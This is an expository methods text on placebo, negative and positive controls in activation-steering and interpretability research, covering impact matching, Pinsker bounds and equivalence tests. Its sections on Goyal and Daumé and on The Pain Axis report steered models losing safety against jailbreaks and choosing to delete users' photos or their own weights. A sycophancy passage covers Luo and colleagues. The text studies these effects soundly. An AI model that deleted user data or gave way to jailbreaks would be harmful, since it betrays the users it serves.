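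The energy readout still falls by 0.40 in one arm and only about 0.07 in the other, even though food-seeking rises equally in both. This counts against the earlier worry that the readout merely tracks whether the policy is about to step towards food. It also shows that the policy can seek food 20 points more often with hardly any change in represented energy.

It does not reveal whether the edit worked that way too. With b for the effect of a one-unit fall in energy, as before, and a separate side effect for each vector,

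edit: 20 = 0.40·b + s₁
longer placebo: 20 = 0.067·b + s₂

These are two equations with three unknowns. If b is 0, both side effects are 20 points. If b is 50, the edit has no side effect and the placebo's is 16.7 points. The matched results are consistent with any value of b from 0 to 50.

Even the factor of 3.3 is uncertain. If the placebo's effect on food-seeking grows with the square of its length, as the effect of a general disturbance might, a factor of 1.8 is enough and the readout falls by only 0.04. A random vector might also never add 20 points, whatever its length, because it breaks the policy first.

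### When impact matching is sound

Impact matching can work if the outcome can still differ after the match. Consider a state in which the policy has two equally likely actions. A KL divergence of 0.144 means that the probability of one action has risen to 75% and the other has fallen to 25%. Two interventions with that divergence change the behaviour by the same amount and can differ only in which action they make more likely.

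With four equally likely actions, equal divergence constrains behaviour less. Suppose the treatment raises the probability of "step towards the food" from 25% to 50% and lowers the other three equally, while the placebo does the same for "stand still". Both have a divergence of 0.131, but the agent steps towards the food 50% of the time under the treatment and 17% under the placebo. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, so equal divergence constrains any one behaviour much less.

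Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, uses this kind of match to study whether language models can report changes to their own activations. After an edit, the model answers whether its computation has changed. A model might say yes because it responds to any disturbance at all, so Ferrara compares each edit with a random direction that should disturb the output equally. The measure is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which averages two KL divergences:

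JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2.

It is the same in either order, and it has a finite maximum. The procedure feeds a fixed text to the model with and without the edit, computes the divergence at each position, and averages. It then chooses the length η of the random vector that minimises

|mean JS for the random vector of length η − mean JS for the treatment|.

Ferrara argues that giving a random placebo vector the same norm as the treatment is not enough, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the network uses. It therefore does less damage downstream, which makes the treatment look more distinctive than it is. This is a reasonable expectation, but it is not guaranteed, since a treatment may lie along a direction that hardly affects the output. In Ferrara's data, the model Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of its readable answers under a random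 vector of equal norm and in 29.5% under the treatment. These reports don't measure damage, but they suggest that the placebo was not too weak to detect.

Matching was also difficult in practice. The random vector reached a divergence of 0.231 against a target of 0.234 for Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.080 against 0.057 for Mistral-7B, an overshoot of about 40%. The placebos for the other six models were equal-norm vectors, although some captions in the paper describe all eight placebos as impact-matched. The two targets also differ fourfold, so even perfect matching would have tested the two models at different doses.

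A treatment and a placebo can cause the same average divergence but distribute it very differently across runs. Suppose the treatment causes a divergence of 0.2 on every prompt, while the placebo causes 0.6 on a third of prompts and none on the rest. Both average 0.2, but a model that reports a change only when the divergence exceeds 0.5 would report one in a third of placebo runs and in no treatment runs. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of the divergences as well as the average.

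Whether a verbal report is separate enough from the matched quantity depends on where researchers measure the divergence. Because the edited network produces the report's tokens, an edit can push the answer directly towards "yes", just as it can push a sum towards the wrong digit, without the model detecting anything about its own state. Ferrara calls this *first-order leakage*. If researchers matched the divergence at the yes-or-no token, the two-action problem would return and the reports would shift by equal amounts, but the reports can differ if they match it on other text.

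A difference would then mean that the model responds to more than the average size of the disturbance. It would still not establish introspection, because one of the two directions may simply favour the word "yes". In some runs, Ferrara lifts the edit before the model reads the question, which prevents the edit from distorting the question itself. (No model's reports told edits from sham runs better than chance, so the matched placebo had no positive result to explain away.)

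### Matching on entropy or on KL

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply matching to the language a model uses by default. Llama 3 8B tends to answer in English when the prompt leaves the language open, and their method, Neural FOXP2, edits internal features to make it start its answers in Hindi. A prompt counts as a success if the probability of Hindi tokens at the start of the answer and a language detector's score for Hindi both rise enough.

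The design includes two placebos to test whether the edit's effect comes merely from sharpening the model's probabilities or disturbing them in some general way. One placebo matches the edit's change in *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, which measures how widely the probabilities spread over the tokens. The other matches its KL divergence over the first tokens of the answer. The appendix gives success scores of 0.78 for the edit, 0.32 for the entropy-matched placebo and 0.35 for the KL-matched one. These numbers deserve little weight, because the appendix does not state whether anyone measured the placebo scores, and it labels two of its other tables as placeholders, one of which contains the same 0.78.

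Entropy does not depend on which tokens are likely. If a model moves from 90% English and 10% Hindi to the reverse, its entropy stays the same while the KL divergence is 1.76. A placebo could match this change in entropy by leaving the model unchanged. Saha and colleagues suggest temperature scaling as an entropy-matched placebo. Their edit lowers entropy, so the placebo must lower the temperature. This makes the most likely token more likely, so the placebo cannot make Hindi the first choice where that token is English.

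The KL match is stricter, but it overlaps with the outcome because both depend on the first few tokens. *Pinsker's inequality* limits how far the total probability of any group of tokens can move:

change in probability ≤ √(KL/2).

At the stated divergence of 0.056, the limit is about 0.17 for both the edit and the placebo. The gap between Hindi and English can change by at most twice that, about 0.33, but the appendix reports a change of 0.85. The divergence and the reported change can both be right only if they come from different texts, for instance if one Hindi token at the start made later Hindi tokens more likely.

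Sometimes no acceptable match exists. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) studies agents whose actions depend on their reasons, their memories and a representation of their own state. The rival explanation was that these agents simply produce more varied output. Making the control agents more random raised the entropy of their output but did not reproduce that dependence. The study also tried to build a control with equal entropy, computed in four ways that range from the exact wording to the type of action. The registered criterion allowed a gap of 0.15, but the best candidate had a gap of 1.171 on its worst measure, so the study does not describe any of its controls as entropy-matched. An agent can word the same action in many ways, so a single adjustment to randomness is unlikely to fit all four measures.

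### Performance matching in consciousness research

Researchers who study awareness have a similar problem. They may compare brain activity when people report seeing a picture with activity when they report seeing nothing. But people tend to be better at identifying the pictures they report seeing, so the difference in brain activity may reflect how well they did the task rather than whether they were aware of the picture. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* argues that researchers should isolate task performance whenever they compare reports of awareness. It adds that performing at chance does not prove that a person was unaware.

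A common measure of performance is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. Someone who detects 84% of the pictures and wrongly reports one on 16% of blank trials has a d′ of about 2. So does someone with rates of 50% and 2.3%. Equal d′ means that both separate pictures from blanks equally well, although one says "yes" far more often.

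*Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing* describes an experiment in which reports of awareness differed widely between two conditions with perfectly matched d′. The researchers could find this difference because they matched the conditions on d′ and compared the reports. If they had matched the conditions on the reports, the reports could not have differed.

The meaning of the remaining difference is open to dispute. *The Validity of d′ Measures* discusses the criticism that people may fail to report what they saw because they lack confidence in their judgement. A difference in reports at equal d′ could then be a difference in caution. *Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing* treats underconfidence as a reason to improve the reports rather than abandon them.

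Matching performance can also bias the comparison. Suppose awareness itself helps people identify pictures. To equalise performance, researchers must then make the task easier in the less aware condition, perhaps by using a brighter picture, so the conditions differ in brightness as well as awareness. If they instead keep only the trials where performance happens to match, they select on something the condition affects, which can cause the same bias as dropping failed runs. Similarly, a placebo that must be three times as long as the treatment to match its effect on behaviour introduces a difference in length.

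The two measures must also be comparable. *Dos and don'ts in response priming research* considers experiments in which a briefly shown picture, the prime, affects how fast people respond to a later one. Researchers should test whether people saw the prime by using the same pictures, feature and responses as in the main task. If the main task is to say which of two pictures contains an animal, the awareness test should be to say which of two primes did, rather than to describe the primes freely. Similarly, a policy's matched behaviour should involve states and actions like those of the outcome. Otherwise, interventions that disturb the matched behaviour equally may disturb the outcome unequally.

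### Five ways out, and where each fails

The available remedies replace the circular match with an assumption.

| What researchers match or compare | Assumption | Case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence on neutral inputs | Disturbance there predicts disturbance on the test inputs | The edit's side path operates only when food is in view |
| A different behaviour | The target does not affect it, and the side path affects both behaviours in the same proportion for both vectors | Low energy slows the agent by itself |
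| The shift in the target variable | The readout registers what later layers use | Two edits share a side path |
| Whole dose-response curves | The scale for disturbance captures the side path | The edit directly favours the action in question |
| A pattern across outcomes | Rival explanations predict different patterns | A side path mimics the whole pattern |

Matching on *neutral inputs*, as Luo and colleagues do, allows a strength to be chosen without using the outcome. Suppose the energy researchers match both vectors at a divergence of 0.10 in states with no food in view. With food in view, the edit's divergence rises to 0.40 and the placebo's stays at 0.10. Energy may matter most when there is food to find, or a side path may depend on the sight of food. Matching on neutral inputs does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does allow a difference to appear, and it is the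 best default for a language model.

Matching on another behaviour requires a stronger assumption, that low energy does not itself affect that behaviour. Suppose the equal-norm placebo slows the agent by 2.5%, while the edit slows it by 5%. Doubling the placebo equalises the speeds, and the placebo then adds 12 points of food-seeking and lowers the energy estimate by 0.04. Compared with this placebo, the edit adds 8 more points of food-seeking and lowers the energy estimate by a further 0.36, which gives an effect of about 22 points per unit of energy. But if low energy itself causes half of the edit's slowing, matching on speed removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The original placebo was already strong enough, and the effect should be 37 points per unit.

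Matching a placebo on *the target variable* makes little sense. The random vector would have to be 20 times as long to lower the readout by 0.40, and scaling its effect on food-seeking in proportion would give 120 points, which is impossible. A placebo that actually lowered represented energy by that much would also be a second energy treatment.

Comparing two treatments this way is more useful. The researchers could adjust a steering vector and a set of activations copied from a low-energy run so that both lower the energy readout by 0.40. If the change in energy causes the whole effect, food-seeking should rise equally under both. If it rises by 20 points with the vector and 5 with the copied activations, the vector's side path adds 15 points more than the copy's, assuming the readout is equally accurate for both. Equal rises would be weaker evidence, because the two edits may carry the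 same unwanted content.

Researchers who compare *whole curves* do not have to choose a single point. These invented figures show the rise in food-seeking at three levels of off-target KL, with the placebo averaged over many random vectors.

| Off-target KL | Energy edit | Average placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +5 points | +0.4 points |
| 0.04 | +10 points | +1.5 points |
| 0.16 | +20 points | +6 points |

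The edit's effect doubles when the divergence quadruples, as the small-edit formula predicts for an effect with a consistent direction. The placebo's effect grows in proportion to the divergence, as a general disturbance would. The edit's effect is about three times the placebo's at the highest dose and more than ten times at the lowest.

The curves also make it possible to match the placebo and the edit on behaviour without circularity, because the outcome is then the divergence each needs to produce the same behavioural change. Raising food-seeking by 6 points takes a divergence of 0.16 with the placebo but only about 0.014 with the edit. This is good evidence that the edit is selective for food-seeking, though a direct push on "step towards the food" would need just as little divergence.

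Ferrara proposes to use such a curve to separate leakage from access to an internal state. The method estimates m₀, the rise in reported changes that remains as the output divergence approaches zero, and compares it with the average rise m̄:

leakage share = 1 − m₀/m̄.

If edits raise the rate of reports by 10 points on average and by 4 points in the limit, the leakage share is (10 − 4)/10, or 60%. Ferrara calculates no share, partly because the average rise was only 0.14 points, and a ratio with a denominator so close to zero is meaningless. Ferrara also lacks a check on whether the edited part of the network had contributed to the answer.

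A deeper problem with the limit is that Ferrara's model estimates m₀ at zero dose, where the edit changes nothing and the run is a sham. If a network responds smoothly, its reports at that point must equal those in sham runs, even if it reports larger changes perfectly, so the leakage share would be 100% for any such network. A better test would be whether reports rise at nonzero doses whose effect on the output is too small to measure, or whether they rise faster with the treatment than with a placebo.

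Predicting a pattern across several outcomes reduces the dependence on dose, because explanations can differ in the direction of an effect as well as its size. For the language units in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, the treatment damaged the chosen language by 1.395 and other languages by only 0.006, while the placebo damaged each by 0.013. If damage grew in proportion to strength, a placebo about 107 times as strong would match the treatment on the chosen language, but it would also do 1.395 of damage to the others, over 200 times as much as the treatment did.

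Luo and colleagues tested whether their vector against sycophancy makes a model more factual or just more contrary. For each of 64 science facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user asserts a wrong answer and a matching prompt in which the user asserts the right one. Either change should make the model favour the true answer more when the user is wrong. When the user is right, a more contrary model should favour the true answer less, while a more factual model should favour it at least as much as before.

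Luo and colleagues tested two models, Qwen and DeepSeek, with two ways of scoring the possible answers. When the user was wrong, the vector raised the true answer's score in all four combinations. When the user was right, the score held up only for Qwen with one of the scoring methods. In the other three combinations it fell by between 0.125 and 0.292, more than the 0.10 drop they had allowed in advance. If the experiment had included only mistaken users, all four results would have looked like improvements.

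The results changed when the models wrote freely and three people rated the answers. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and 3 points more often when the user was right, so it passed. Qwen gained only 1.6 points when the user was wrong, too little to pass. A predicted pattern can therefore hold for one measure of a behaviour and fail for another.

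For the foraging agent, the researchers can usefully test the edit in states with no food in view. If the edit makes the agent hungry, the agent should start to explore, whereas a direct push on "step towards the food" should have no effect there. If exploration increases, the direct push is therefore an unlikely explanation. The agent might also explore more if the vector represents food in general rather than a lack of energy, so the researchers would need another outcome that should differ between these two cases.

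## Outcomes that should not change

If the energy vector represents food in general, it should affect everything the invented agent does with food. Suppose the agent has also learned to carry food to a store, for a reward that does not depend on its own energy. A vector for food in general might make it carry more, but low energy should not, and might make it carry less, because a hungry agent eats what it finds. If the edit increases carrying, that is evidence against the claim that the vector represents energy.

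Carrying food is a good negative-control outcome because the suspected side path can affect it but the target variable cannot, at least in the direction that matters. Many other outcomes look just as suitable but could never reveal the side path.

| Suspected side path | Outcome that could reveal it | Outcome that could not |
|---|---|---|
| The vector favours turning right, because food was usually on the right in the examples | Turns at the forks of an empty maze | Distance walked, which is the same for left and right turns |
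| The vector favours the letter C, because C was usually the intended answer | The same questions with the letters moved to other answers | Accuracy on questions without lettered answers |
| The vector makes a language model contradict its user | Agreement with users who are right | Fluency, since a contrary answer can be perfectly fluent |
| The vector disturbs the policy in general | A task the policy only just manages | A task it always or never completes |

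An outcome can also fail because the target affects it, as low energy might affect the agent's speed.

The last row of the table describes a real case. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested a small Gemma model on the GSM8K mathematics problems before and after five kinds of steering. It scored 0.00 before steering, and none of the five changed that. The model often found the right answer but did not give it in the required format, so the score had no room to fall. (With more lenient marking, the steered and unsteered models did about equally well.)

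Reasoning tests are a popular control, but they may be too insensitive. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three models to be more harmful, to hallucinate less or to be less biased, and measured what else changed across 17 datasets. Scores on two multiple-choice reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 10% in one model. A researcher who checked only reasoning would have concluded that the steering affected only its target. Reasoning can still suffer, as Raj found with mathematics problems.

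Siu and colleagues square the changes, average them and take the square root, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. Steering against one kind of hallucination, for example, made a Gemma model's political answers more left-wing and a Llama model's more right-wing. Shifts of +10 and −10 points would have a plain average of zero, but this method gives 10.

### Changing one fact and keeping the next

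*RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) introduced an early formal test of whether an edit to a language model changes one attribute and leaves others alone. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the test, illustrates it with Paris and Tokyo. Experimenters copy part of the model's internal representation of Tokyo into its run on Paris. The edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. *SAEBench* averages a *cause* score, which measures whether the intended attribute changes, and an *isolation* score, which measures whether the others stay the same.

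This average, like the arithmetic mean of completeness and selectivity, can hide how an edit failed. An edit that does nothing and an edit that changes every attribute of Paris to Tokyo's both average 0.5, so researchers should report the two scores separately.

Language is also a questionable control here. If an edit places Paris in Japan, the model's answer for the language spoken there might reasonably change to Japanese as well, so even a clean edit could get a low isolation score. The first letter of the city's name would be a safer control, because it does not depend on the country but would change if the edit copied too much information about Tokyo.

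Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on a Llama 2 model. Distributed alignment search, which they trained with an objective that combines several tasks, performed best.

### Specificity under changed conditions

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. *General* specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control* specificity means it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. *Robust* specificity means it still preserves that related behaviour when conditions change, such as under a deliberate attack.

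Their main experiment concerns models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models to refuse these requests less often, then checked whether the models still responded safely to harmful requests. For the changed condition, they put *jailbreaks*, texts written to get round a model's safeguards, in front of the same harmful requests. The table shows the results of steering with a simple difference between averages.

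| Model | Complies with harmless requests that sound dangerous | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety fell by 5 to 30 points with the jailbreaks in all 20 combinations of model and method, but it mostly remained intact without them.

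The contrast comes partly from the tuning. For each method, Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. Plain harmful requests therefore helped set the strength, so of the two, only the jailbreaks were an independent test of the edit.

Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss of safety to similar activations. Harmful requests with a jailbreak produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so in their account, a vector meant to make the model comply with harmless requests also makes it more likely to comply with these. However, they compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so their results do not rule out that a random vector would also have weakened the safeguards.

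Their second experiment steered models to answer from a supplied text rather than from what they had learned in training. For example, the text might claim that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. After steering, the Qwen model gave the text's answer 80% of the time, up from 55%. Its accuracy without any text hardly changed, from 42% to 40%. But when the text contained an irrelevant fact, such as who won in 1996, its accuracy fell from 25% to 4%.

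Goyal and Daumé count this as a failure of specificity. It is a practical problem but weak evidence of a side path. A model that relies more on the supplied text should also be easier to mislead with it, so the target variable can affect this outcome. The outcome is a fair negative control only if the target is reliance on *relevant* text.

### Correction or opposition

Some negative controls change what a successful result appears to mean. Luo and colleagues used mirrored prompts, in which the user is wrong in one version and right in the other. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, their anti-sycophancy vector seemed to make the model oppose the user rather than correct mistakes.

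This conclusion doesn't depend on the placebo vectors. Comparing the steering vector with a random direction can show that the steering vector is unusually effective, but both explanations predict that.

Even the combination that passed is unimpressive. When the user was right, the vector raised Qwen's score for the true answer by 3.06, so there was no sign of the fall that Luo and colleagues had been looking for. But when the user was wrong, the vector did not increase the number of facts Qwen got right, which went from 51 out of 64 to 50.

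### Moving the answer labels

A steering vector can depend on the format of the examples used to build it. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. In the examples they used to build the vectors, the letter A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then froze the vectors and gave the letters new meanings.

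A vector meant to push the model from "taboo" towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it encodes the meaning, but should still favour C over A if it encodes the letter. The effects below are changes in the difference between two answers' log probabilities, minus the effect of random vectors of equal length, averaged over four models and three pairs of labels.

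| Letters in the test | Effect measured by the old letters | Effect measured by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As in the examples | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Two letters swapped (average of three versions) | 3.63 | 0.92 |
| All three letters moved (average of two versions) | 3.04 | −0.65 |

In every version with new meanings, the effect followed the old letters more than the meaning. When all three letters moved, the vectors pushed the models slightly away from the intended answer.

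Adding two effects reproduces these figures fairly well. Suppose the vector adds 3.6 to the gap between the old letters and 1.0 to the gap between the intended meanings, in each case raising one answer as much as it lowers the other. The predicted total is 4.6 with the original letters. After a swap, the prediction is 3.6 by letter and 1.0 by meaning. After all three letters move, it is 3.1 by letter and −0.8 by meaning. If so, a little over three quarters of the apparent effect came from the letters.

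The comparison with random vectors did not reveal this. With the original letters, the steering vectors outperformed the random ones by 4.63, which would normally count as strong evidence that the steering vectors carry the concept.

Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the order of the rows, giving 108 conditions. A vector that had favoured C now tended to favour Z or 3, wherever that label stood in the list, though less strongly. In this test, three of the four models followed the old letters more than the meaning, while Qwen followed the meaning more.

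The letter effect depends on where researchers collect the activations. When Gao and colleagues built the vectors from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the possible answers, the effect fell by 98%. They also isolated the directions that most influence the choice between letters. These directions contained 15.4% of the vectors' squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, so most of each vector contributed little to the result that seemed to confirm it.

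The problem does not occur with every dataset. With a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the effect again followed the letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen. With Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, OK or good, the effect followed the meaning in all five relabellings. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate an effect on written answers or miss it. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but no clear effect on written answers. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic but slightly lowered the multiple-choice score.

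### A vector for pain and a choice of two buttons

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) combine many of these controls. In 25 language models, they averaged the activations for sentences about pain and subtracted the average for sentences about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral facts. Then they tested whether the resulting vector makes a model behave as if it were in pain.

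The behavioural test used three Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Tagliabue and colleagues first fine-tuned them to stop replying that an AI feels no pain. In each trial, the model talked with a user and had to press one of two buttons. The design comes from experiments in which injured animals choose to take painkillers, so one button was supposed to relieve the model's pain, often with a drawback. When pressing that button would also delete the user's poems and family photos, the 32B model pressed it in 54.7% of trials with the pain vector and never without it.

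This looks like an animal giving something up for relief, and a second result seemed to support this interpretation. Working relief buttons removed the vector when pressed, while fake ones did nothing. When pressing a button also had a harmful consequence, the two larger models pressed again in 24–72% of trials after a working button and in 88–97% after a fake one.

Tests with random vectors of equal length undermined this evidence. In the 32B model, the gap between fake and working buttons was 58 points with the pain vector and 52 with random vectors. The model evidently repeats its choice more often while *any* vector is active. Without the random condition, the fake button would have looked like a convincing placebo for relief.

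Tagliabue and colleagues then removed the promise of relief and varied the alternatives. These results show how often the 32B model's first choice was the option named first.

| Choice | No vector | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
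| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the user's photos, or their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

In tests of harmful deletions, including one on the 72B model, the pain vector produced the harmful choice in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without a vector.

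No button offers relief here, so a wish for relief cannot explain these choices. The model deleted the photos more often without the promise of relief than with it. When one button offered relief with no downside and the other did nothing, the 32B model chose relief in 56% of trials with the pain vector and 86% without a vector.

The lamp tests whether the model is acting only to make something happen. If so, turning on the lamp should suffice. The spam folder tests for a general preference for deleting things, because both buttons delete something. Hostility to the user is also an unlikely explanation, because the model was just as ready to delete its own weights.

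Fear and sadness test whether any unpleasant emotion would have the same effect as pain. Fear had no more effect than a random vector. Sadness produced almost as many harmful choices as pain when the alternative was a button that does nothing, but far fewer when the alternative was the lamp. If Tagliabue and colleagues had offered only the button that does nothing, they would have seen only a slightly larger effect from pain than from sadness.

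The comparison with random vectors is weaker than it first appears. The original experiment's p-values were as low as 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, but they came from many scenarios and only ten random vectors. Tagliabue and colleagues later tried 100 more on the 32B model. In four comparisons without a promise of relief, at most 5 of the 100 matched the pain vector. With 5 matches, the permutation p-value is 6/101 ≈ 0.06. On the original buttons, which promised relief with a downside, 22 of the 100 matched or exceeded the pain vector overall (p ≈ 0.23).

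### What unchanged accuracy can rule out

To test whether the pain vector just made the models worse at everything, Tagliabue and colleagues asked the 32B model factual questions. It gave 138 correct answers out of 200 with the vector and 137 without it, so the vector does not seem to have impaired its knowledge.

However, the factual questions are not sensitive enough to rule out disruption. The random vector also left 138 of 200 answers correct, yet it raised harmful choices from almost nothing to between 8% and 21%.

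A second test is closer to the button task. It has 130 easy questions with two possible answers, each asked with the answers in both orders. The 32B model got 99.6% right with the pain vector, which is good evidence that it could still choose sensibly between two options. The 72B model got only 76.5% right, compared with 100% without the vector, so some of its harmful choices may reflect general confusion.

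Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the vector disrupts harm avoidance and does not make the model try to escape its state. The evidence against escape is strong, because the model makes the harmful choices even without a promise of relief, it chooses free relief less often, and its repeated pressing depends on whether any vector is active.

"Disrupted avoidance" fits the results less well. A model that no longer avoided harm should choose between deleting the photos and deleting the spam more or less at random. The 32B model chose to delete the photos 94% of the time, so something made it favour the harmful option.

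In another control, which supports the same conclusion, Tagliabue and colleagues asked the model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. Without a vector, it always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. With the pain vector, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. As with the mirrored prompts for sycophancy, reversing the question should have reversed the answer, so they do not treat the choices as a preference for harm.

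A vector built from descriptions of suffering might make the model more likely to name whichever option describes a painful loss. A button that protects the user's photos from deletion would test this, because its description uses much the same words as the harmful button's. If the vector pulls the model towards those words, the model would name the protective button more often too, but it would not do so if the vector only weakens its avoidance of harm.

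The strength of the vector also limits the conclusions. Tagliabue and colleagues searched for a strength that had a visible effect and left the replies coherent. At half that strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times that strength, they depended heavily on which button came first. Conversations in which the user insults or manipulates the model raise its activations along the pain direction, but in 140 such conversations without the vector, the model chose the harmful button in none of 560 trials. The button results therefore show what adding the vector can do, but they don't establish what this direction normally does.

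### Pain, or a representation of someone in pain

Williams (2026) objects more generally to research of this kind in *Do bots feel bad?*, which assesses three other studies that claim to find *functional valence* in language models. Functional valence refers to states that play the causal role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model experiences anything. Williams argues that the studies leave key features of these states untested, and that their methods do not adequately separate the states from preferences, value judgements, the attribution of feelings, or role-play.

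The objection also applies to the pain vector. A model playing a character in pain would presumably use a representation of pain to do it, and adding the vector might make the model play that character. Random, fear and sadness vectors cannot rule this out because they probably would not produce that character. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

The paper's best evidence on this point comes from reading activations without changing them. Across 420 short conversations and the 25 models, activations along the pain direction averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean when the user mistreated the model and 0.60 below it when the user was suffering. Fear and other negative emotions showed the opposite pattern, so the pain direction does not just detect distress in the text.

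Two further controls show that wording alone does not explain the result. Hostile messages contain "you" far more often than accounts of the user's suffering do, so Tagliabue and colleagues wrote kind messages that also address the model. These scored −0.03, well below the hostile ones. The researchers also rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, as in "I'm an idiot", which roughly halved the increase over neutral conversations.

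None of this shows whether the pain direction represents the model's own pain or that of whoever speaks next, because Tagliabue and colleagues took each reading just before the model's reply, when the model is the next speaker. Williams describes a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues that found separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but no significant ones specific to humans or to the AI assistant. The model used the same directions for users, characters in stories and itself. If the pain direction works like that, it would respond the same way when the model speaks for a fictional character under attack, which researchers could test directly.

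### Why "no significant change" is not "no change"

A negative control is reassuring only if the measurement is precise enough to detect a change that would matter. The 32B model's factual accuracy rose by half a percentage point with the pain vector. If the 200 answers in each condition were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −9 to +10 points, so the result is compatible with no change but also with a loss of 8 points.

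An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that nothing changed. Small or noisy experiments rarely provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, so a worse experiment makes an edit more likely to appear specific. Goyal and Daumé found no significant change when one of the methods they tested lowered a Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 49% to 44%. With 500 independent questions in each condition, the 90% interval for the change would run from about −10.2 to +0.2 points, which is too wide to show that the model's knowledge was intact.

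An *equivalence test* replaces the usual null hypothesis of no change with the hypothesis that the change is at least Δ in either direction. The researchers choose Δ beforehand as the largest change they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a change of −Δ or lower and one against a change of +Δ or higher. At the 5% level, the edit passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −Δ and Δ.

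Suppose the energy researchers measure how often the invented agent bumps into walls, and set a margin of 2 points.

| Change in wall-bumping (90% interval) | Significant change? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 points (−0.8 to 1.2) | No | Yes |
| +0.5 points (−4.5 to 5.5) | No | No |
| +1.0 point (0.4 to 1.6) | Yes | Yes |
| +4.0 points (2.5 to 5.5) | Yes | No |

In the second row, the experiment is too imprecise to support a conclusion, but many papers would report the result as "no side effect". In the third row, the change is real but too small to matter by the researchers' own standard.

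If a change in only one direction would be a problem, a single one-sided test, called a *noninferiority test*, is enough. Luo and colleagues used one for the prompts where the user was right, with a margin of 0.10 (10 points) that they had set in advance. For the DeepSeek model's written answers, the 99% lower bound on the change in correct facts was −6.3 points, which is above −10, so the model passed.

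It would have failed with a margin of 5 points. The order matters because researchers who see the interval before choosing the margin can always pick one just wide enough to contain it.

The right margin depends on how much bias it allows. The test would accept a 2-point change in wall-bumping. If food-seeking is ten times as sensitive to a disturbance, as in the earlier example, that change could accompany a false rise of 20 points in food-seeking, which is as large as the effect the researchers found. To limit the bias to 5 points, they need a margin of 0.5 points. They can estimate the ratio between the two sensitivities by giving the agent random vectors of several strengths and measuring both behaviours, though the energy vector's side path may affect them in a different ratio.

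Small margins require many runs. If the agent bumps into a wall in 10% of runs and the edit has no effect on that rate, a margin of 2 points requires about 3,900 edited and 3,900 unedited runs for an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 0.5 points requires about 62,000 of each. Pairing runs with shared seeds can lower these numbers considerably, but a more sensitive outcome can help even more because it allows a wider margin. If the agent's approaches to inedible objects that look like food are as sensitive to the side path as food-seeking is, a margin of 5 points on those approaches limits the bias in food-seeking to 5 points. At the same 10% starting rate, that margin requires about 620 runs of each kind.

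## Positive controls and the reading of null results

An equivalence test can show that a behaviour hardly changed, but not why. Suppose the energy researchers run enough episodes to establish that a new edit changes the invented agent's food-seeking by less than 2 points. Perhaps energy has no influence on food-seeking. There are three other explanations:

- The edit missed. The policy still acts on the old energy level, for instance because later layers restored it.
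- The dose was too small. The agent may respond only when its energy is nearly gone, and the edit did not lower it that far.
- The measurement was blind. The agent may already seek food whenever any is in reach, so the score has no room to rise.

Each pair of explanations needs its own control.

| Which explanation? | Control | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| No influence, or a missed edit | A separately trained readout several layers later | If its estimate stays put, the edit missed |
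| No influence, or too small a dose | Activations copied from a run with almost no energy left | If food-seeking rises, the dose was too small |
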